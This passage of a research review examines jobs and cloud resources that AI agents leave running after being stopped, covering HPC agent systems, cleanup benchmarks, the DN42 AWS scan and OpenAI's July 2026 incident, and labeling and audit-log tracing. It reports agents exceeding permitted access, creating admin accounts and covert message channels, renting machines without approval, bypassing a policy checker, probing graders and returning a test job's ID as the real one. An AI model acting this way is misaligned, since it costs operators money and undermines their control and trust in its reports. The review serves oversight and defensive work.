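In one test, Xie and colleagues disabled the service's connection to one site. The service submitted a replacement to another site 34 seconds after detecting the failure, and cancelled the original attempt once the connection returned. During the outage both attempts existed, and the service could not monitor or cancel the first. Because of this risk, Nelson wanted the original call to end before the caller tried again. In another test, the service moved a job that was stuck in one site's queue to a different site. Xie and colleagues do not mention cancelling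 the original queue entry, which could have started later and repeated the work if it was left in place.

Cancellation would probably also miss jobs submitted by other jobs. Diamond Agent does not isolate the user's code, which runs with the user's permissions, so a running job could submit new ones if the site allows it. The new jobs would have no handle, and the orchestrator would have no record of them.

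### ASCEND

In ASCEND, the agent on the researcher's laptop does the work that Diamond Agent gives to a service. It submits a job, reads the logs, repairs the code and resubmits the job. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting a bug in a program that used two GPUs. The job failed 2 minutes and 47 seconds after its allocation began. The repair changed one line, and the new job started 29 seconds after the log recorded the failure. A similar case took two rounds of repair. Both cases used Claude Code. Liu and colleagues did not keep transcripts, so nobody can check how much a person helped.

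Killing this agent stops the retries, because only the agent submits them, but any jobs already queued remain and the researcher has to deal with them. Each retry was a new Slurm job with its own identifier, so a researcher who had noted only the first job's identifier could not use it to cancel the second job. ASCEND has no single handle that covers all the attempts.

An agent may also submit the same job twice if the connection drops after Slurm accepts the job but before the agent receives the reply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ASCEND does not detect this. The agent could give each job a unique name in advance and search the queue for that name before retrying.

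ASCEND includes an optional program that checks job requests against a site's rules. In a test with 30 deliberate violations, it rejected 29 and held the other for a person's approval because it was for 10 node-hours, above the automatic limit of 8. (A node-hour is one machine for one hour.) The program also wrongly denied 3 of 14 legitimate requests. The program's limit applies to each request separately, so ten requests for 7 node-hours each could pass and use 70 in total. Liu and colleagues propose a cumulative budget and a cap on retries but have not built the full scheme. The agent can also bypass the checks by calling `sbatch` directly, as it did in the recorded bug repairs.

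### Extra jobs in the Flux study

Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, come closer to measuring surplus jobs. They set up a five-machine AWS cluster running Flux, another scheduler, and asked an agent using Google's Gemini to run a molecular simulation. The agent had up to ten attempts to turn a written request into a Flux command, submit it, check that the job was running and return the job's identifier. Of 432 runs with differently worded requests, 423 succeeded (97.9%).

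The agents made more than one submission per run on average, mainly because they retried. After a failed submission, an agent sometimes submitted a smaller test job on one machine, then returned its identifier as if it were the real job's. The test job eventually timed out.

It is unclear how often this happened. One passage attributes six of the nine failed runs to agents requesting too few resources, while another attributes seven of the nine to faults in Flux or exceptions in the job. Sochat and Milroy mention only two cancelled jobs in the whole experiment.

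They cleared the whole queue between runs, so leftover jobs could not accumulate, but they did not report how many jobs they removed. Their software recorded every tool call and could inspect the queue, so a repeat of the study could count leftover jobs with little extra work by listing the queue just before clearing it.

Agents named the job in only 22 cases, about 5% of runs, so an operator who plans to find an agent's jobs by name should require agents to name them. All the job commands included a duration, which should limit how long a forgotten test can run.

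In a second experiment, Sochat and Milroy ran 220 jobs across six cloud clusters, with an agent launching each job. In five of these runs, the model's API became unavailable and the software ran the original command without the model. None of the five runs completed. The agent process was still running, so this was not a test of stopping an agent, but it does show that the software may still launch a job if an operator blocks the agent's access to the model, for example by revoking its API key.

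### Retries in Kubernetes

The agents in Sochat and Milroy's *Agentic Orchestration* also used Gemini. The program that submitted their Kubernetes files and enforced the five-minute limit allowed up to ten attempts for most steps and notified the agent when a run timed out.

Sochat and Milroy note that a failed attempt usually needs cleanup before the next one, but they did not measure how often cleanup failed. They also told the agent to number its Jobs, which avoids name conflicts and leaves completed Pods for a person to inspect. But an undeleted Job can then go unnoticed, whereas with a fixed name it would conflict with the next attempt and someone would have to deal with it.

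The cluster added machines automatically, so a leftover Pod could keep a rented machine running. The study's scaling tests used up to five machines at about $1.68 an hour each. If stuck Pods kept all five running for a 60-hour weekend, the machines would cost about $505.

The four systems compare as follows if an operator stops the agent, including any program that runs it, and it never returns.

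| System | Who manages the work afterwards | What cancellation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Agent | The Task Orchestrator, which can start retries and later rounds | A task, but coverage of every retry and child job is not specified |
| ASCEND | Nobody, unless the researcher knows about the jobs | Jobs that someone selects in Slurm, with no built-in link between retries |
| Flux dispatch agent | Nobody, unless the person who made the request checks the queue | Jobs that someone selects in Flux, with no described link between retries |
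| Kubernetes framework | Nobody enforces the five-minute limit, and Kubernetes keeps acting on the stored objects | The current run, with removal of earlier attempts not described |

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a design from the company Enclawed that puts a lease on the job itself. A supervisor pauses each process of a parallel job when its lease lapses, but renewal depends on the machine reporting that nobody has tampered with it, not on whether anyone still needs the job.

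### Benchmarks that score cleanup

Most benchmarks for agents score whether the agent completed the task. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also scores some of the cleanup. The study tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a database cluster, with three attempts at each. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup.

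Only two of the 12 tasks had cleanup checks, and neither was about jobs or machines that the agent had created. In one, agents had to repair a data service and clear a marker to close the incident. They passed 1 of the 54 cleanup checks. In the other, they had to correct a Slurm configuration, and they passed 188 of the 432 cleanup checks, which covered packaging residue and incorrect scheduler limits. The Slurm task accounts for 89% of cleanup checks, so the overall pass rate depends mostly on it.

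InfraBench also hides its grading criteria from the agents. Some may have failed because they didn't realise they were supposed to clean up, and might do better with an explicit instruction.

The results are still relevant to leftover compute because Gao and colleagues found that agents tended to stop once the system appeared to be working. An agent that had launched test jobs could stop at that point and leave them running. InfraBench's design includes a "Decommission" check for whether an agent has removed requested resources without leaving anything behind. A future task could apply this check to jobs and virtual machines.

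Such a task would also need to penalise agents for deleting too much. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score for removing leftovers by deleting everything on the cluster. Gao and colleagues reviewed the agents' commands and found a few destructive ones, such as deleting live database files during a repair.

### Cleanup in evaluation tools

Researchers who test agents often run them in sandboxes, which also need removing afterwards. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this with the command `inspect sandbox cleanup`. According to UK AISI's *inspect sandbox*, the command takes a type of sandbox, such as Docker, and removes all environments of that type unless the user supplies an identifier for a single one. Running it without an identifier could therefore interrupt other evaluations still using that type of sandbox.

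A separate package, *inspect-k8s-sandbox*, listed on piwheels, adds Kubernetes sandboxes to Inspect. The reference page for the cleanup command does not specify which Kubernetes objects the command would delete. Before relying on it, an evaluator could create a Job from inside a test sandbox, run the command and check whether the Job still exists.

Dreadnode, a company that hosts sandboxes, has commands to list those still running and delete them one at a time. Its guide *Inspecting compute* recommends these commands when an evaluation or training run appears stuck. The delete command needs the provider's identifier for the sandbox, not Dreadnode's internal one, so an operator should record the provider's identifier at the start.

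Some projects instruct the agent to clean up after itself. In *TestJack* (2026), which uses agents to audit coding benchmarks, the agent must label every Docker container with its task and trial. At the end of each trial, it must remove the containers with that label, along with temporary files and any images it no longer needs, but keep its reports and logs. If an operator kills the agent before this step, the containers remain, but they are still labeled, so the operator can run the same removal command.

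### An experiment that would measure leftovers

No study appears to have measured how often agents leave compute behind. An experiment to do so would need an isolated cluster and a cloud account with a spending limit. Liu and colleagues postponed their full comparison for lack of an isolated cluster, because one version of the agent would have run without enforced rules on machines that other people were using. With that in place, each run could go as follows:

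1. Record every job and resource that already exists, and add some that belong to simulated colleagues.
2. Give the agent a task that involves submitting work, and state which jobs, if any, should continue after it stops.
3. End the run in a way chosen at random. The agent could finish normally, receive SIGTERM or SIGKILL, or lose its credentials, its model API or its network connection. Some of these events should come just after it sends a request, before the reply arrives. If the event leaves the agent process running, end the process too.
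4. List everything that exists immediately afterwards, again after an hour and again after a day. The later checks would catch scheduled jobs, retries and replacement machines.

The main results would be the number of orphans, the computing time they used after the agent stopped, and the amount of wanted work that the agent or a cleanup program destroyed. Suppose an agent submits one training job that should continue after the agent stops and three test jobs that should not. An operator kills the agent, and each test job then uses one GPU for two more hours. The result would be three orphans and 6 GPU-hours. If the agent had cancelled all four jobs before it stopped, the result would be no orphans but one wrongly cancelled job.

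The experiment should compare agents given no advice on cleanup, agents told to clean up, and agents whose jobs have leases controlled by a separate supervisor. An instruction might help when an agent finishes normally, but it cannot help after SIGKILL unless the agent has already cleaned up. Leases should work in both cases. Comparing the groups would show how much of the problem better instructions can solve.

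Researchers should test the scoring program before trusting its results. When Liu and colleagues tried an automatic checker for numerical results on ten deliberate defects, it caught only six at first, partly because of faults in the test itself. Another of their graders initially gave ASCEND 10 out of 10 and a general coding agent 6 out of 10, but after corrections both scored 10. Researchers could plant known orphans and wanted jobs, then check that the scorer distinguishes them. The scorer should also run under an account the agent cannot use, because Gao and colleagues recorded 22 commands in which agents probed the grading system.

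A few dozen runs would be too few to measure a rare problem. If 100 independent runs produced no orphans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If 20 of 200 runs left at least one orphan, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Researchers would need 200 runs for each model and each way of stopping the agent to compare them with this precision.

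## Case reports of compute created by agents

In two well-documented cases from 2026, agents created compute on their own initiative. In one, an agent rented AWS machines to scan a hobbyist network. In the other, agents created Pods and load balancers inside OpenAI's infrastructure. People stopped the agents in both cases, but neither case proves that any resource kept running afterwards.

### The DN42 scan

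DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques internet providers use. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a request that an account called JertLinc3522 posted on the project's code-hosting site on 9 May 2026. The poster claimed to be an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and build an index of it. It asked the administrators to register it because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. They closed the request, pointed it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

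Later that day the agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, the agent planned to scan a huge block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It had picked five large AWS instances for this. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that each had 48 virtual processors and that the agent also set up load balancers and Lambda functions. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

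The full scan could never have finished, so the machines would have kept running until someone stopped them. One participant estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2^64 addresses would take on the order of a thousand years at that speed, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets.

The agent rented the machines before the maintainers had agreed to anything, and repeatedly reminded them that the cluster was "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Some participants then set out to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources, which Lan Tian, quoted in *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, describes as a "silent consensus". They asked it for long calculations and sent it through a pointless opt-out procedure. This may have made the bill higher than if everyone had ignored the agent.

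The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, citing the charges on their card. About an hour later, someone claiming to be the operator emailed DN42's mailing list, said the AWS bill was $6,531.30 and asked for donations in Ethereum. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

### How one template can create many machines

The operator blamed the bill on the agent repeatedly deploying the same CloudFormation template. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates a group of resources, called a stack, from a file called a template. According to AWS, a stack can include instances launched by the template, and terminating the stack also terminates its resources.

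A CloudFormation stack's name must be unique within an AWS Region. If the agent deploys a second time under the same name, CloudFormation either updates the existing stack or rejects the request, depending on the command. If the agent picks a new name, CloudFormation creates a second stack with its own copy of everything in the template.

Suppose a template contains five instances, one load balancer and two Lambda functions. An agent deploys it, doesn't wait long enough to see the result, and tries again with the current time in the stack's name. After six deployments, the account has 30 instances, six load balancers and 12 functions. If the agent remembers only the last stack and deletes it, 25 instances remain.

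An agent can avoid creating duplicate stacks by basing the stack's name on its run identifier and using the same name for every attempt. A template that gives a resource a fixed name can also prevent duplicates, because the second stack fails when it tries to reuse that name. If the template lets AWS generate all the names, there is no name conflict to stop the second stack from creating duplicates.

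The size of the bill is consistent with the operator's explanation. At roughly $3 an hour each for machines of this size, the five machines would cost $360 a day, about an eighteenth of the original bill. One DN42 participant who refused to donate mentioned "30 aws servers", which would match six deployments of five machines, but 30 machines would cost only $2,160 a day at that price. Load balancers, network traffic or more copies could account for the rest of the bill. The number 30 may also have been a guess.

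### The expiring key

In its first message, the agent said its user had set a deadline for the following week because its AWS key would expire then. AWS's ordinary access keys don't expire on their own, and its temporary credentials last at most 36 hours, so the operator may have planned to deactivate the key by hand.

Either way, expiry, like revoking a key, would not have stopped the instances, and AWS would have charged for them as long as they ran. At the assumed $3 an hour each, 30 forgotten machines would cost about $15,000 a week.

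The agent treated the date as a deadline for joining the network, but it was also the last day the agent could delete its own stacks.

The operator's plan for a replacement agent had a similar gap. They proposed giving it a restricted AWS key for connecting to other DN42 participants and limiting its scans to 100 megabits per second. The key would prevent a repeat if it could not launch machines. The speed limit would make scans less disruptive, but it would not prevent machines from being forgotten.

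### How much of the DN42 account is verifiable

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, examined where the details came from. The agent's original request is behind a login on the DN42 site, and the email about the bill isn't in the mailing list's public archive, so the published accounts depend on Lan Tian and on statements by the operator.

| Detail | Source |
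|---|---|
| The agent's request to join DN42 | Lan Tian, who reproduces the text |
| Five large instances | The agent's own pull request |
| A stop after about a day | The operator's message, which Lan Tian reports |
| A bill of $6,531.30 | The operator (Lan Tian also gives it once as $6,531.10) |
| Repeated deployments and duplicated resources | The operator |
| A reduction to $1,894 | The operator |

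It isn't certain that an AI agent wrote the first message. One participant in DN42's chat channel thought it did not read like an agent's work and found the talk of deadlines suspicious. A request for donations gives someone a motive to invent or inflate a bill, but a fraudster would have had little reason to announce later that AWS had cut the bill by 71%. The operator could settle the matter with records from the AWS account, but does not appear to have published any.

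None of the accounts shows whether anything kept running after the operator stopped the agent. In their message, the operator mentions stopping the agent but not deleting the machines, load balancers or functions. The operator may have deleted everything within minutes and not thought it worth mentioning.

The bill is also weak evidence of whether anything kept running after the operator stopped the agent. AWS's billing data can lag by a day, so a figure the operator gave an hour after stopping the agent would probably not include later usage. The later figure of $1,894 is no better, because it is the amount AWS agreed to charge rather than a measure of what ran.

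If the operator did leave resources behind, finding them would have required checking more than the five machines in the pull request. DLT, an AWS reseller, advises checking every Region for instances, load balancers, disks, snapshots and fixed IP addresses. The safest approach here would have been to list the CloudFormation stacks in every Region, delete the ones the agent had made, and then check for anything it had created outside a stack.

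### OpenAI's cleanup in July 2026

In July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI had to clean up after a much larger group of agents. While OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the agents exceeded their permitted access and reached parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the response in unusual detail.

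OpenAI investigated after a monitoring alert on 19 July. It stopped the evaluation's active runs, and responders dealt separately with what the agents had created.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| First hours of 20 July | Terminated six Pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models, and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages |
| Later on 20 July | Blocked the evaluation from running at all |
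| By 23 July | Received reports that all workloads using this family of internal research models had shut down, and locked the models' weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had found after the earlier shutdown |

Responders had to find the Pods and accounts individually, because stopping the evaluation would not normally delete either. An administrator account uses no computing power, but anyone with its password or token can use it to create more resources.

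OpenAI has not published when each agent stopped and when its Pod ended, so it is unclear whether any of the six Pods outlived the agent that created it. Some of the agents may still have been running when responders deleted their Pods, and others may have finished days earlier. The cleanup does show that responders treated stopping the agents and removing their Pods as separate tasks.

An earlier part of the incident is better evidence that something an agent creates can last. On or soon after 26 June, an agent created a persistent user account in OpenAI's internal software store. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account there on 5 July, more than a week later. They took that copy of the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It doesn't say when the agent that created the account stopped.

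On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found and used files that earlier agents had left in shared storage. An operator who deletes only running Pods can miss such files, which cost almost nothing to store and do not appear in a list of active workloads.

The same group of agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment, which could have exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to traffic from the internet. Such a load balancer can do harm even if it runs none of the agent's code and adds little to the bill, because it stays open to outside traffic until someone removes it. On 20 July, OpenAI added controls to stop anyone creating more internet-facing load balancers. Its account of the initial response gives no date for removing the existing ones.

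On 12 July, agents also created Pods in two clusters connected to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not run the clusters, and stopping its evaluations would not by itself have deleted the Pods. When an agent creates compute in another organisation's account, the agent's operator may have no legitimate way to remove it and then has to tell the other organisation what to look for. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, eight days after the agents created the Pods and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

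Besides deletion, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage. A rebuild is far more disruptive than deleting six Pods, but it can also remove unlisted changes that agents with administrator access may have made.

The checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on 29 July was a saved version of a model, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent set it up. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which suggests that it was still available to answer requests but received few. It is still relevant to cleanup because OpenAI found it six days after receiving reports that all workloads in the family had shut down. If a well-resourced response team working from its own records can miss a running model, a small organisation could easily miss a single virtual machine.

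### Smaller reports

*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he was not sure what else it had changed.

This is a thin anecdote, since Smith doesn't name the services or say what they cost, how Posta discovered them or how long they lasted. Signing up for them may not have started any machines. The story appears in an article about a Solo.io product for overseeing agents, which the company says it built partly because of Posta's experience. Smith published the article on 21 September 2026, and no later case of unrequested cloud resources seems to have become public by early October.

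In Posta's story, unlike the larger cases, the request had nothing to do with the cloud, so he had no reason to check an AWS account afterwards. The DN42 operator at least knew that the agent had an AWS key and a task that needed machines.

A personal blog post, *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, describes an agent in a Docker container on a laptop. The agent's subscription to a language model expired around 5 March 2026. When the owner looked on 7 March, a scheduled task was still starting every ten minutes and sending the model requests, which the provider refused. Two days at that rate comes to 288 attempts. The owner could stop the container directly, so this was much easier to clean up than a cloud machine. But the case shows that cutting off an agent's model may not stop the program that calls it.

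Ordinary software has left cloud machines behind in the same way. Bamboo, Atlassian's program for building and testing software, can rent EC2 instances. According to Atlassian's *How do I shut down my elastic instances*, if someone restarts the Bamboo server without first shutting down its instances, the instances keep running but Bamboo can no longer control them, so the user has to terminate them through AWS. This is stronger evidence of the mechanism than any of the agent anecdotes, because Atlassian itself describes the behaviour as expected.

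Some expensive incidents involve no leftover machines. InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside that of a small agency, which usually paid $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its AWS keys and used them to run language models. The charges were for individual model requests, each of which ends once the model has replied, so blocking the keys would stop most of the spending at once. In the DN42 case, the machines would have kept adding to the bill even with the keys blocked.

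### Why the cases do not give a rate

OpenAI's report is reliable, and one such case is enough to show that agents can create Pods, accounts and load balancers without permission. The DN42 case is weaker evidence because so much depends on the operator, but repeated deployment is a well-understood way to duplicate resources, and an agent could easily do it.

The cases can also help organisations plan a response. OpenAI needed people who could stop the evaluations and people with permission to delete Pods, remove accounts and change cloud settings. The DN42 operator needed a list of stacks. In Posta's case, someone would have had to think of checking AWS.

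Case reports can't be used to estimate how often agents leave compute behind, because nobody knows how many agents had the chance to do so. Three incidents would be a rate of 0.3% if 1,000 agents held cloud credentials in 2026, but 0.0003% if a million did. The number of incidents is just as uncertain, because a machine that costs $4 a month may never be noticed, and a company that finds a larger one may delete it without reporting it.

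Counting published articles would make the error worse. Kelly, InfoQ and *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* all retell the DN42 case from Lan Tian's account, so four articles describe one incident. Much of the coverage is probably due to the agent's absurd plan and the operator's request for donations, since a forgotten training job would have been less entertaining even if it had cost more.

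People also leave resources behind, so a count of leftover resources will include some that agents didn't create. In *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*, Vogel describes being billed after he thought he had deleted a database and several machines, and says he hears similar stories from students.

Future incident reports would be more useful if they included when the agent created each resource, when the agent process stopped, when the agent's credentials stopped working, and when the resource ended. Readers could then calculate how long each resource outlived the agent. The operator would also need to say whether anyone had taken responsibility for the resource in the meantime.

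## How labels, tags and audit logs identify the creator

After stopping an agent, an operator can look for the jobs and resources it left behind by searching for an owner label or by searching the audit log. An owner label, which cloud providers usually call a tag, is a name and value attached to a job or resource to show who or what is responsible for it. The audit log is the control plane's record of which identity made which request, and when. Searching by label is quicker, but it works only if the label was attached before the agent stopped.

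### A minimal set of labels

Five labels cover most of what an operator needs to know about an unfamiliar machine.

| Label | Example | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | `run-7f3a` | List everything that one run created, and leave other runs alone |
| Agent | `model-tuner` | Check the agent's other runs if its software or instructions were at fault |
| Responsible person | `m.lopez@example.org` | Ask whether anyone still needs the work |
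| Purpose | `compare learning rates` | Judge how much harm deletion would do |
| Expiry time | `2026-10-12T18:00Z` | See that the work is overdue, even if nobody replies |

AWS's *Tagging your Amazon resources* suggests tags for the owner and the project, and AWS allows 50 user-created tags per resource. For agents, the most important addition is a tag identifying the agent's run. The program that starts the agent should generate this identifier before the agent makes any requests. Searching for that tag will find a machine even if the agent stopped before receiving the machine's ID.

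Slurm and Kubernetes enforce their own time limits, but an expiry label has no effect until a person or another program reads it and acts on it.

Some systems restrict what a label can contain. Kubernetes limits label values to 63 characters and doesn't allow spaces, colons or @ signs, so it would reject the last three examples in the table. Those values can go in annotations, which accept almost any text but don't work in label searches.

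If there is room for only one value, it should be the run identifier. The operator can keep the other four in a central list of runs, stored somewhere that outlasts the agent. If the responsible person leaves, the operator can then change one entry in the list instead of the labels on 40 machines.

### Two runs under one account

Suppose two runs of an agent share an AWS access key. Run A launches a GPU machine at 10:02, and run B launches one at 10:03. An operator kills run A and wants to terminate its machine. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, shows the same user and the same key for both launches. It also shows the internet address each request came from, but the addresses will match if both runs were on the same computer. If the operator terminates both machines to be safe, run B loses its work.

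A shared Slurm username or Kubernetes service account causes the same problem. However, a token that Kubernetes issues to a Pod contains the Pod's name, which can appear in the audit log. The name distinguishes two agent runs only if they run in different Pods.

On AWS, the solution is to give each run its own session. A program starts a session by assuming a role and receives temporary credentials. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the log record of each request made with those credentials includes the session's name. If two runs use the same role but their sessions are called `run-a` and `run-b`, the operator can tell their launches apart.

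Sessions can also have tags. Cribl, a software company, uses them to let several callers share a role but have different permissions. Each caller's session has an `Actor` tag with a value such as `admin` or `reader`.

### Enforcing labels in Slurm

An agent can label its own work, but it may omit the label. In Sochat and Milroy's Flux study, agents rarely named their jobs. An agent can also copy the wrong identifier or deliberately use a false one.

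A platform can reject unlabelled requests or add the label itself. To add the right run identifier, it has to know which run sent the request.

Slurm sites can do this with a submission plugin. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, Slurm's central service passes every job request to the plugin, whichever command the user ran. The plugin can change the job's settings or reject the job. TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin*, a guide for its GPU cloud customers, gives the example of using the plugin to make sure that jobs have comments for resource tracking.

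The plugin receives the submitter's user ID, which does not identify the run if several runs share a username. The program that starts the agent could put the run identifier in an environment variable. `sbatch` sends its environment to Slurm's central service, so the plugin can copy the identifier into the job's record and reject any job without one. The job inherits the variable by default, so any batch jobs it submits will have the same identifier.

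This method does not work for `srun` and `salloc` because they do not send their environment to the central service. SchedMD suggests a different kind of plugin for them. An agent that controls its own environment can also change the variable. The method therefore protects against forgetting, but it protects against deception only if each run has its own username or a separate service submits the jobs.

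Slurm has several fields that could hold the identifier:

- **`comment`** is free text. The job's owner can change it while the job is running, and Slurm's accounting database stores it only if the site has turned this on.
- **`admin_comment`** is also free text, but only a privileged user can clear it. The accounting database always stores it.
- **`wckey`** is a key for grouping jobs in accounting reports. If a site enforces these keys, users can submit jobs only under keys that the site has given them, so a key works better for an agent or a project than for a single run.

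`admin_comment` is usually the best field for a run identifier, partly because some sites already use `comment` for something else. *RFE* (Abecassis, 2021), a request to SchedMD, describes a site where users put memory settings in `comment` and a script applies them to the machine. A plugin that replaced the comment with a run identifier would break this setup.

Changes to a job can also overwrite a label. Debian's sample *job_submit.lua* script sets a default comment whenever someone modifies a job without supplying one. If a site adapts the script and keeps this part, a user who changes a job's time limit could overwrite a run identifier stored in `comment`.

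### Enforcing labels in Kubernetes

Kubernetes admission controllers receive the requester's username and can add or check labels. If each run has its own service account, a controller can work out the run identifier from the username and add it as a label to every object the agent creates.

A rule that labels every object with its requester would mark a Job's Pods as the Job controller's, because the controller, rather than the agent, requests them. The module should instead add the identifier to the Job's Pod template when the agent submits the Job.

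Anyone with permission to update an object can normally change or remove its labels. Updates go through admission control, so an administrator can add a rule that rejects changes to the run identifier.

### Enforcing labels in AWS

In AWS, session tags identify the caller. According to AWS, they apply to every request made with the session's credentials, and CloudTrail records them. A role's trust policy, which controls who can assume the role, can refuse any session that lacks a `run` tag.

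A machine does not receive its creator's session tags, so the agent has to supply a `run` tag with the run's identifier in the launch request. An administrator can write a policy that makes AWS reject the request if that tag is missing or does not match the one on the session.

Session tags reliably identify the creator only if the agent cannot choose them. The program that starts the agent should therefore request the session and give the agent the temporary credentials. If the agent may later assume a second role, the program should also mark the `run` tag as transitive, because AWS otherwise drops it at that step.

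A service control policy, which limits what the accounts in an AWS organisation can do, can include a condition, described by the security vendor Native, that blocks a creation request if a given tag is absent. These policies do not apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account. An Auto Scaling group may therefore launch untagged machines that the agent could not have launched directly.

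AWS also has tag policies. According to AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency*, their basic rules check a tag's value if the tag is present but do not require the tag. A policy could reject a machine tagged `CostCenter=Fun` but accept one with no tags. AWS warns that strict rules can prevent a service from launching the machines it needs to scale.

AWS's *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* (2025) announced that these three tools, which create resources from files, can check for missing tags. In AWS's example, Terraform stops with an error because a log group has no `Owner` tag. An administrator has to activate the check, which can warn the user or block the deployment. An agent that calls the EC2 API directly bypasses the check.

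Anyone with permission to tag an existing resource can change its tags. An administrator can prevent this by allowing the agent to add tags only in the request that creates the resource.

| Label | Who can change or remove it later |
|---|---|
| Slurm `comment` | The job's owner, unless a plugin prevents it |
| Slurm `admin_comment` | Privileged users |
| Slurm `wckey` | The job's owner, usually only before the job starts |
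| Kubernetes label | Anyone who can update the object, unless admission control prevents it |
| AWS session tag | Nobody during the session, but a new session can have different tags |
| AWS resource tag | Anyone with permission to tag the resource |
| AWS tag starting with `aws:` | No customer, because AWS reserves these tags |

### Where labels get lost

A label on a parent often doesn't reach the things the parent creates.

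| Parent and child | Does the child get the label by default? | How to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Job to Pod | No | Put the label in the Job's Pod template |
| Kubernetes CronJob to Job | No | Put the label in the CronJob's Job template |
| Spot Fleet or EC2 Fleet to instance | No | Put the tag in the fleet's launch settings |
| EC2 instance to disk | No | Request tags for disks as well as instances |

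The label needs to be on the CronJob, in its Job template, and in the Pod template inside that. If it is only on the CronJob, searching for the run's Pods by label returns nothing, even while an evaluation is running. The operator can still trace a Pod back to the CronJob through its owner references.

AWS's *Tag a new or existing Spot Fleet request* explains that fleets have separate settings for tags on the request and tags on the instances. If an agent puts its run identifier only on a fleet request for ten instances, a search for that identifier finds the request but none of the instances. The missing tags do little harm if the operator cancels the request and terminates its instances. They matter more if the operator leaves the instances running while looking for someone responsible, because a colleague who finds one will see no owner.

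Disks are harder to label. AWS says that users can tag disks attached to a Spot Fleet's On-Demand Instances but not those attached to its Spot Instances, and that EC2 Fleets have the same restriction except for the `instant` type. Disks that outlive the machines in a mostly Spot fleet could therefore have no run identifier.

Other software can have the same gap. In *Support Propagation of AWS VM Build Infrastructure Tags to Attached EBS Volumes*, Raven asks the software company Harness to fix its build tool, which tags instances but not their disks.

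Tags can also be missing because a role lacks permission to add them. AWS Batch, a service that runs queued jobs, can launch Spot Instances through a fleet role. According to AWS's *Spot Instances not tagged on creation*, the policy AWS once recommended for this role did not include permission to tag machines at launch. AWS now recommends a different policy, but an account that still uses the old one can launch untagged machines even if the agent specified tags.

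An operator can catch most of these problems by launching one small example of each kind of resource, then searching for its run identifier. Any part missing from the results needs its own label.

### Tracing a machine through the audit log

If a machine has no run identifier, the operator can search CloudTrail for the request that launched it. AWS's *Why do I have running Amazon EC2 instances that I didn't launch?* lists eight kinds of AWS service that may have launched the machine, including services for containers and data processing. If one of them did, the log shows the service as the caller, and the operator has to find out who set it up.

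In a hypothetical case, a run called `run-41` creates an Auto Scaling group called `workers` at 14:05 on 1 June. The group keeps three machines running. An operator kills the agent that afternoon but misses the group. On 20 August one of the machines fails, and the group launches a replacement at 02:10. The operator notices the new machine the next day and traces it as follows:

1. The operator searches CloudTrail for the machine's ID and finds the `RunInstances` request. The caller is `AWSServiceRoleForAutoScaling`, with the session name `AutoScaling`.
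2. The machine has a tag that AWS adds automatically, `aws:autoscaling:groupName`, with the value `workers`.
3. The operator searches for the request that created `workers`. It is dated 1 June at 14:05, and its session name is `run-41`.
4. The operator finds the `AssumeRole` request that started the session. It shows which program requested the session, and its session tags.
5. The operator looks for later changes to the group. If a colleague raised its capacity in July, someone may have taken responsibility for the machines, and they may not be orphans.

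The first record is typical. Xiao's *Extract User Identity from AWS Cloudtrail* includes a record with the same caller and another in which Elastic Beanstalk is the caller and the user name is blank.

AWS's source identity field records the original user even after several changes of role. It could help with the third step but would not help with the first, because according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, CloudTrail does not capture it when an AWS service is acting. AWS does not check that the field's value is true, so the agent should not be able to choose it.

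Tracing a machine to the agent can take more steps. If the agent used a CloudFormation template, the operator also needs to find the request that created the stack. If a Lambda function launched the machine, the log record can include the function's identifier, which the operator can use to look for whoever created the function.

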